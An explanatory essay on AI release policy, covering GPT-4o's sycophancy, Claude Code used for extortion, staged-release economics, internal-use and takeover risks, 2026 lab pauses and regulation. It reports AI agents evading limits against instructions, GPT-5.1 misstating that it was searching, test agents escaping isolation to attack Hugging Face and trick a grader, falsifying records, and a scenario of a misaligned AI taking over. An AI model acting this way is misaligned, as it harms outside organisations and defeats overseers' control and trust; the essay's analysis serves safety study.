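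This quick repair was incomplete. The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Over the following months, some people talked to ChatGPT for hours every day and lost touch with reality. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish that the chatbot caused each crisis, but they were serious enough that OpenAI should have been looking for them. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

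In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which outside experts found safer, though some users complained that it was colder. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A lab can therefore learn about a fault from public use and still face commercial pressure to reintroduce part of it.

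OpenAI's testers had sensed the flattery, and a test like Anthropic's would probably have confirmed it, so OpenAI didn't need the public to discover it. The crises are a better argument for learning from large numbers of users, because they were rare and took time to develop. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In late 2024, it had run a month-long study with MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. At a rate of 0.07%, a group that size would include fewer than one person with these signs on average.

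Still, OpenAI had some warning. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher there, tested how an earlier model answered questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Even with millions of conversations, a company can find a rare harm only if it looks for it.

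### Faults that appeared only in long tasks

The persistent model OpenAI tried out with its staff in 2026 had passed the company's usual tests because those tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. In the contest where it published its results against instructions, the model spent an hour finding a way past the barrier. A ten-minute test would have shown it staying within its limits.

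OpenAI's safeguards had a similar weakness because many of them judged one action at a time. The model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together produced a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI did not say how long it paused access while it built better safeguards.

Finding these faults required giving the model real work that lasted for hours or days, which OpenAI's own employees could do. A public release would have exposed the same behaviour in many more places at once, among customers who were less able to recognise it, and what the model had done to other people's systems would have been hard to reverse.

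Finding a fault is also easier than removing its cause. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing access and describing the failures in detail. But he does not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for a model that will get around its restrictions whenever it can to finish a task, because such a model will get better at escaping. OpenAI also retrained the model, so his criticism applies only to the part of the problem that retraining didn't fix, and nobody outside the company can tell how large that part is.

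### Extortion with Claude

Testing by employees reveals much less about what criminals will do. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacker had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal personal data and threaten to publish it. According to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*, the hacker targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services, and some ransom demands reached six figures. Claude helped with the break-ins and advised on which data to take.

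Anthropic said its existing safeguards against misuse were generally effective but that criminals were continually looking for ways around them. After discovering the scheme, it banned the accounts, passed information to the authorities and developed an automated screening tool. The hacker had already reached all 17 targets by then, so these measures could protect only later targets.

Release mattered more in Anthropic's case than in either of OpenAI's. Experts hired to play the criminal might have found that Claude would help with each step, but they would have had to guess which steps a real criminal would combine and how far the scheme would get. Trusted partners would not have revealed this either, because a lab chooses them partly for their honesty. Anthropic didn't need hundreds of millions of users to learn it, only some customers it had not vetted, but the people whose data the hacker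 stole were harmed in the process.

Attackers also change their methods, so this kind of learning has to continue. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CyberScoop (2026) reported that one of them was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

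The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of distillation. This may mean that stricter safeguards and restricted access work. But Fable had been publicly available for only part of the summer, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

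### Replaying old conversations

Before a release, a lab can now find some of the faults that public use would reveal. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that starts with real conversations between users and an older model. OpenAI removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. It then searches the new replies for faults and estimates how common each fault will be after release.

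OpenAI tested whether it could predict a model's faults before release, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before the release and compared them with what happened afterwards. It made the same comparison in retrospect for three earlier releases. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a fault that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages might be estimated at 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

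The method would also have caught the one new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in those releases. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while telling the user that it was searching. Ordinary tests had missed this. Models also rarely classify simulated conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all traditional tests.

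This method would probably have found the flattery in the GPT-4o update if OpenAI had searched for it, because ordinary conversations were enough to bring it out. Whether that would have stopped the update depends on what OpenAI did with the results, since it already had a warning and launched anyway. The method is less suited to the mental health crises because it simulates a single reply rather than weeks of conversation. It also can't measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it won't show what people will try once a model can do something new.

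OpenAI has these conversations because it released earlier models. A lab with no users, such as Safe Superintelligence, would have to use data from elsewhere. When OpenAI tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The results were less accurate but still useful, and outside testers could do the same without a lab's private data. Public release therefore does help labs make later models safer, as OpenAI says, but a developer can learn from realistic use before releasing each new model.

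To test agents privately, OpenAI used 120,000 work sessions by its own employees and had another model simulate the files, websites and programs that the agent would use. A private simulation can therefore cover the kind of work in which the long-running model failed, but a session recorded with a less persistent model may end before the failure would appear.

### When a small release pays

A lab can reduce the expected harm from a faulty model by releasing it to a few users first. Suppose a new model has a serious fault that private tests have a 50% chance of finding. If the tests miss it and the lab releases the model to everyone, the fault does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 50 units.

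Now suppose the lab releases the model to a small group first. If the tests have missed the fault, this first release does 10 units of harm but exposes the fault in 80% of cases, and the lab withdraws the model. In the other 20%, the lab goes ahead with the full release and the fault does another 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.5 × (10 + 0.2 × 100) = 15. Private testing alone would have to catch 85% of such faults to keep expected harm that low.

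A trial among staff could reduce the harm further. If the trial did 2 units of harm and exposed 60% of the faults that tests had missed, following it with a small public release would lower the expected harm to 0.5 × (2 + 0.4 × 30) = 7. This assumes that the public group is as good at finding the faults staff overlooked as it is at finding others, which is optimistic if both groups use the model in similar ways.

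The lab also has to act on what it learns. If it ignored half of the warnings from its small release, as OpenAI ignored its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, the release would stop only 40% of the missed faults. Without the staff trial, the expected harm would be 35, which is lower than 50 but much higher than 15.

Starting small works in this example because the first release does far less harm than the full one. If the first release did 100 units of harm, the expected harm from staging would be 0.5 × (100 + 0.2 × 100) = 60, which is worse than releasing the model to everyone at once. The two approaches break even when the first release does 80 units of harm. A flattering chatbot is well below that level, because its harm grows roughly with the number of people who use it. A model that could help someone make a pathogen may be above it, because one user could do most of the damage. A lab that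 fears such a fault should improve its private tests or keep the model closed, since neither a staged nor a full release is a reasonable way to find out whether the fault exists.

### What three economic models assume

Economists have studied this choice more formally, and their advice differs mainly because they assume different things about how people discover harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, however many sectors have adopted the technology. Adopting early therefore doesn't help people learn about the risk, and it may be permanent, so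 Acemoglu and Lensman recommend starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and adding others slowly.

In the numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology are stuck with it. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the chance that the technology is disastrous to about 8%. Under the best plan, the technology reaches every sector in about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

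In the model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong and because, with faster growth, more of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The figures concern a whole economy and are of little use in deciding when a lab should release a chatbot. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that early use might help people learn, as it did in the extortion case.

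Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm is discovered only through use and that wider use makes discovery more likely. To illustrate his model with made-up numbers, suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and there is a 26% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. A single period of full use loses 0.04 on average, so if there were nothing to learn from use, it would be better not to release the system.

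But full use in the first period reveals whether the system is harmful. If society can withdraw a harmful system and keep a harmless one, it gains 0.74 on average in the second period, far more than it lost in the first. If it can't withdraw the system, full release loses 0.08 over the two periods, but release to half the population still gains about 0.14, because it has an even chance of exposing a harmful system and limits the lasting damage to half. If the chance of harm were 40%, an irreversible release would not be worthwhile at any scale.

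Gans also considers cases where researchers can find the harm in a laboratory, without public use. The chance to learn is then no reason to hurry a release, and it can be a good reason to wait if the release is irreversible. He thinks laboratory learning works well for things like medicines and buildings but less well where harm depends on how people change their behaviour. The flattering GPT-4o update was only partly suited to laboratory testing. A test could have measured the flattery in the model's replies, but the effect of months of such replies on vulnerable people was much harder to discover in advance.

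*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) comes closest to modelling the decision a lab faces. In the paper, a developer can release an AI model to everyone, or test it on a limited group and then release or withdraw it. A larger group is more likely to produce useful information, but each additional person adds less. For example, testing on a quarter of the users needed to guarantee an answer might give a 50% chance of getting one. If there is little uncertainty about harm to society, the developer should release the model immediately. If there is a lot, it should test first, using a smaller group the more harm each user is likely to do.

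Left to itself, the developer in this model tests on too many people and releases some AI systems that society would be better off without, because it bears only a small part of the harm to others and is more optimistic than everyone else. Customers normally restrain it somewhat, because they pay less for a product they expect to harm them. That restraint disappears when they overlook the harm, much as GPT-4o's A/B testers preferred the flattering version.

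Making developers pay for damage afterwards isn't enough, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to owe much. Guerreiro and colleagues would instead have a regulator limit the size of the first release and decide, after seeing the results, whether to allow a wider one. They cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a developer restricting a release to learn about risks. The example fits only loosely, because Anthropic's main aim was to give defenders time to repair their software, and Anthropic, not a regulator, decided what happened next.

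Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small test can do only a small amount of damage. Their test stage is useful only if the developer can still withdraw the AI model afterwards. If a release is irreversible, they would allow it only if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harms. A regulator would have to judge this from private tests and simulations. Since these are worst at finding rare faults, the regulator should demand a wide margin of safety before allowing the release.

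## Is internal use more dangerous than public release?

In all three economic models, harm begins when people outside the developer start using the technology. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the gravest dangers begin earlier, inside the lab. In mid-2026, Anthropic and the US government were both keeping models from the public. Lifland tentatively argued in *Beware delaying public deployment* that delaying release may do more harm than good unless the lab also slows its research and its own use of the model.

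### How a model could shape its successors

Lifland describes a cycle that can end in an AI takeover. He defines takeover as an AI seizing control of the world, either for goals no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group. A lab first uses a new model for AI research, before the public can use it. The model helps build a more capable one, which the lab then releases. If the released model is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise the lab uses it to help build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

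Lifland thinks that testing each model and holding it back until it passes would probably come too late, even though the catastrophe in this account follows a release. A misaligned model that does all of a lab's research can set the goals of the successor that takes over. In *AI 2027*, his group's scenario, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December Agent-5 is superintelligent, and the leaders of the company and the government defer to it. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, years after people lost their last good chance to intervene.

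In principle, the lab could refuse to release the dangerous successor. Lifland concedes that this would help, because an AI needs more capability to take over from inside a lab than after a release, but he doubts that the refusal would last. A model that capable might fake good behaviour in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to withhold it. A lab racing its competitors would also find it hard to hold back such a useful model, and the model might escape or be worth stealing.

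The weakest step is the one about goals, which Lifland supports with a scenario rather than a real case. While people still choose the training data, read the code and test the result, a misaligned model has limited influence over its successor. Its influence grows as labs hand over more of the work, and is greatest when AI does research faster than people can check it. The argument is therefore more convincing for models that can automate AI research than for most of the models labs held back in 2026. However, Lifland also thinks Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it.

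### What a wide gap costs

When research speeds up, a fixed delay in public release creates a larger gap between a lab's internal models and its public ones. Suppose a lab's best model doubles in capability every year by some measure. A six-month delay gives the lab's staff a model about 1.4 times as capable as the public's. If AI speeds up research so much that capability doubles every two months, the same delay gives them a model eight times as capable.

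Lifland thinks a wide gap makes it harder for society to understand AI and react in time. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, which is partly why nobody acts effectively. A wide gap also means fewer defenders have the best models, outside safety researchers have to work with weaker ones, and a few people hold a lot of power. Giving a model to selected partners would help somewhat, but he guesses it would miss most of the benefits of a narrower gap.

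He accepts that earlier release probably increases misuse in the near term and speeds up rivals' AI research. He guesses that the benefits outweigh this help to rivals, and notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block people from using its models for frontier AI research. If such blocks work, releasing a model would help a lab's rivals less, although they could still distill it.

Lifland would have companies release models that can nearly automate AI research to the public before using them for their own research, which reverses the usual order. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a small step in this direction. One objection is that labs learn about a model's faults by using it, as OpenAI did when its staff tried out the long-running model. Lifland thinks this objection has some force but would rather have labs start with uses that are less risky than AI research. A lab can look for faults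 while limiting the risk by letting its staff use a new model for ordinary office work but not to train its successor.

### Earlier warnings

About a year and a half before Lifland, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made a broader case against relying on pre-release tests. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can harm strangers before anyone has bought it. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or during training it could pursue goals its developers did not intend.

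METR placed the danger even earlier than Lifland does, at the point when a lab builds a model. A lab can stop selling a model or using it internally, but someone could still steal it from the lab's computers. METR therefore wanted labs to forecast models' capabilities and avoid building models they could not handle safely. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary, because it can prevent outsiders from using a model for crimes such as hacking.

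Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, came closer to Lifland's argument in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It warned that a lab could lose control by letting a misaligned system do its AI research, and that a small group could use internal models to gather power without outsiders noticing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was more worried about secrecy. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he guessed that labs typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected leaders to keep AGI secret for longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to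 take seriously.

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that foreign governments would learn the secrets by spying. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He proposed that companies publish their internal models' test scores once these reach a certain level, along with a public argument for why the models are safe. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He thought this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models, but would also let some bad actors learn about new capabilities sooner.

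Kokotajlo's plan would provide much of what Lifland wants from a public release. Ten thousand researchers could look for misalignment and explain to everyone else what the model can do. They would also be a much larger and more independent group than the partners a lab usually chooses. But the plan would do less for the millions of people and businesses who might use the model to defend themselves, and the lab would still decide who gets access.

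### The break-in at Hugging Face

A test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 caused the kind of harm METR had warned about. The company had reduced the safeguards on several models to measure their full ability to exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each working on its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

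Most of the activity came from the unreleased research prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of it, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. The government's pre-release check of GPT-5.6 therefore could not have caught the main problem.

METR found that most of the agents that broke in seemed to be looking for information about the scoring program so that they could trick it. OpenAI (2026) had said at first that they broke in to get the test's solutions. But the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and they wrongly believed that the program would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the break-in did not help them.

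OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. By July 19, other agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. The agents also got into four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

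OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp how serious this was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It believes the monitors it had in place by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

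This is strong evidence for METR's claim that a model can harm outsiders before release. It also supports part of Lifland's argument, since OpenAI had full access to its own systems and still overlooked the problem for weeks. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly communicated without authorisation and tried to get around the limits of their tasks during a training run that contributed to the research model. People who hope to catch a dangerous successor before its release assume that a lab will notice such changes in time.

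But the agents were taking a test, not doing AI research for OpenAI, and neither investigation reported that the agents tried to shape a later model. The break-in therefore doesn't test the central step in Lifland's argument, that misaligned models will pass their goals on to their successors.

It also doesn't show that public release would have been safer. The model was dangerous partly because OpenAI had left off protections it includes in customers' versions. When the company later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, attempts to compromise infrastructure became rarer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. A public release without those protections could have been much worse. Labs often need to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, so some internal tests will always be riskier than ordinary public use and need stronger isolation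 and monitoring.

It is harder to judge how alarming the agents' behaviour was. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the behaviour felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was struck by how many agents cooperated and by their willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. The agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained small falsifications.

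Cotra's comparison is a personal impression, but this behaviour would make a more ambitious group of agents harder to stop. However, the agents' aim was to pass a test, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI reported that some agents called the attack unethical and refused to join, and that a few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data.

The independent investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its repairs or the full extent of the intrusion, so outsiders have to rely largely on OpenAI for information about them.

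OpenAI was not the only company with this problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that Anthropic had described agents escaping test environments to cheat, and that METR had recorded dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants labs to log such cases and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the labs' own investigations.

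### Why biological and cyber risks differ

Hugging Face defended itself with AI models that it ran on its own computers, including a Chinese one, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". One would expect him to say this, since his company's business depends on shared models, but the example supports his view because a company under attack can't wait for a lab to approve its application for access.

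In cybersecurity, wide access to a model helps defenders because the skill needed to find a flaw also helps to repair it. A repair can reach computers around the world within hours, though many owners are slow to install it. Delaying public release for a few months can therefore be useful, as it was for some of Anthropic's partners, but during a longer delay, attackers will eventually get a similar model while most defenders are still waiting for access.

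Biology favours the attacker more than cybersecurity does. Someone might make a pathogen in weeks, but a vaccine takes months at best to develop and longer to distribute. Waiting does little good unless somebody uses the time to prepare vaccines or improve screening of orders for dangerous genetic material. Lifland points out that biological risk is easier to reduce by training a model to refuse certain requests. Few people who want to protect others from disease need detailed help building a weapon, whereas security staff routinely need to know how an attack works.

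A sensible release policy would treat hacking and biology differently. For a model with dangerous hacking skills, a lab could give defenders a head start of fixed length and then release the model widely. The lab should withhold a model with dangerous biological knowledge for as long as determined testers can get past its filters, though it could give vetted biologists fuller access in the meantime. This reliance on filters also makes open weights a greater worry in biology, because anyone who has a copy of the model can remove them.

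Lifland considers a policy that would go further to prevent misuse, in which labs always keep their public models well behind the frontier to give defenders the largest possible advantage. He thinks it might be the best way to prevent catastrophic misuse in the near to medium term. But it would be expensive and require years of discipline, and if a lab gave it up, the public would face a sudden jump in capability. Overall, he expects delayed release to reduce misuse in the near term, is unsure about the next one to five years, and thinks it would probably do harm in the long run. By then, the worst weapons might come from technologies not yet invented, and a society used to advanced AI might handle them better.

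### Which laws reach inside a lab

Lifland complains that many duties in existing laws begin at release, so they may delay the public's access without slowing the lab's own use. He includes the European Union's AI Act, under which developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks in order to offer those models on the European market. California's Senate Bill 53 is more mixed than his complaint suggests. Its main duties for large developers are as follows.

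| Duty | What triggers it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on a model and its catastrophic risks | Public release | Everyone |
| Publish a safety framework that covers internal use | Being a large developer | Everyone, with some redactions |
| Assess catastrophic risks from internal use and summarise the results | Internal use, normally every three months | State officials |
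| Report critical safety incidents | An incident, before or after release | State officials |

The law covers models that a lab never sells, but the public learns much less about them. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed this requirement and made summaries of the assessments confidential. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a developer can propose a different reasonable schedule for sending these summaries.

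Even three months is a long time in this field. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message on May 12, and the company began its investigation less than ten weeks later, on July 19, so the whole episode could have fallen between two quarterly summaries.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern. Developers must publish a report by the time they deploy a model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, their frameworks must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. That risk closely matches the Hugging Face incident, but developers write the frameworks themselves.

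It is also unclear whether the break-in was a reportable incident in California. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that loss of control over a model counts as reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and there are no reports that the break-in injured anyone. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the agents' behavior met that condition. A law meant to give early warning should require a report before it becomes clear that a catastrophe is more likely.

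California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He alleged that OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major lab has identified. OpenAI also said it had been open about the incident and had strengthened its safeguards.

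Lifland also worried that making labs liable for harm would delay public releases without affecting internal use, because he thought internal use caused no direct harm. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents had directly harmed another company during an internal test. If Bonta wins the case, labs will have a financial reason to be careful before release as well as after it. Liability would still do little about the danger that most concerns Lifland, a misaligned model that quietly shapes its successor, since a court would have no damage to assess until it was too late.

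Some proposals would apply before public release. *The FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, defines catastrophic risk to include the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment. Amodei's November proposal would let the government block a training run or internal use. Neither was law by early December.

In September, the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called the recent incidents a warning shot and wrote that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They asked the labs to immediately negotiate a common framework for pacing and to let third parties verify that everyone was following it.

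## What it costs one lab to slow down alone

The legislators addressed all the labs together because a lab that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Researchers built a mathematical model of this problem in 2013. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic partly tested that model when they paused some of their own work without a joint agreement.

### A race between two labs

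*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. How much it values a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

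Suppose two labs have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows how capable it or the other is. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time and succeeds in 80% of its wins, for an expected payoff of 0.40. If one lab cuts its safety to 0.7, it wins about 60% of the time and its payoff rises to about 0.42. The other lab has the same incentive, so they undercut each other until both reach a safety level of 0.5. Neither gains by going lower, because a further cut of 0.01 would raise a lab's chance of winning from 50% to 51% but lower its chance of success after winning from 50% to 49%. The race then has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and each lab's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what each would get if both took every precaution.

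With n labs and an enmity of e, the labs settle on a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. Five labs in the same conditions would settle on 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Two labs with half the enmity would settle on 1 and take every precaution. A higher µ also makes the race safer, because skill matters more to the result and labs gain less by cutting corners.

The race becomes more dangerous when both labs know each other's capabilities as well as their own, because the leader can then take precautions only in proportion to its lead. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals the gap between the two labs. The gap averages a third, so the chance of disaster rises to two-thirds. The labs of 2026 are closer to this case than to total ignorance, since they can test each other's released models and their leads are short.

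The paper assumes that labs choose their safety levels at the same time, but the result changes a great deal if one goes first. In the earlier example of two labs that don't know their capabilities, one lab could publicly commit to every precaution. If the other keeps its safety level at 0.5, the careful lab wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. But the second lab will probably win anyway, so extra speed gains it little, and its best choice is now to raise its safety level to about 0.82. The careful lab then wins one race in three, the chance of disaster drops to about 12%, and both labs have a higher expected payoff than before.

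In this model, slowing down alone is either nearly useless or very useful, depending on how the rival responds. It is very useful only if the rival knows about the commitment, believes it and wants to avoid causing a disaster. With five labs, one lab's restraint would probably achieve less, because the other four would still be racing one another.

The race in the model also has only one finish and one winner. Real labs release a new model every few months, and a lab that is beaten on one release can win the next, so a short pause should set a lab back less than the model implies. The model fits recursive self-improvement better, because a small lead there might keep growing.

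### What stopped in 2026 and what went on

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two sets of pauses between August and November 2026. None of them stopped a whole company.

| Announced | Lab | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until August 28 | Smaller training runs, other research and work on products |
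| September 1 | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models, for several weeks; some cybersecurity tests; new product features | Other model development |
| September 25–28 | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most advanced models, until a restart announced on October 23; the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of models it had already released |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks; some model launches | Other research and development |

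OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face break-in was broader than the two-week pause. The company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI wrote that it fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then decided job by job what could resume. On August 18, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work had priority.

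Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued during the pause, as did much of the research. In mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. This shows that most researchers still had plenty to do, but not how much computing power they used, since a hundred small experiments may use less than one frontier run.

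Anthropic seemed at first to be taking a different course, saying on August 14 that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios suggested that the disagreement could put the two labs on different release schedules. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training after incidents in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In one incident, an outside company had misconfigured a test and left it connected to the internet. In another, Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions nobody had authorised.

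Anthropic's two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because it had stopped only certain training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks), not all work on a model. It wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Most of the training had resumed by September 1, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring.

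Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that these moves began in April, so the July incidents can't explain all of them.

OpenAI's second pause was the broadest of the year because it affected training, internal use and public release. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, and that OpenAI called off its October launch three days after announcing the pause.

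On October 23 OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It now barred frontier models from the internet during training. The pause and restart announcements were four weeks apart, but the pause may have been shorter, since OpenAI could have restarted some work before announcing it.

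News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused in November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei's essay describes a six-week delay to pretraining, which he moved from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the paused launches as a separate voluntary measure. The difference matters to customers, who notice a postponed launch at once but may not notice postponed pretraining until well into the following year.

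Amodei also said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Its 14-day waiting period applies to any new model that "advances the frontier".

### How much ground a lab loses

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, an average of about 1.6 points per six weeks. The six-week figure is rough, because the best score rises in jumps as labs release new models.

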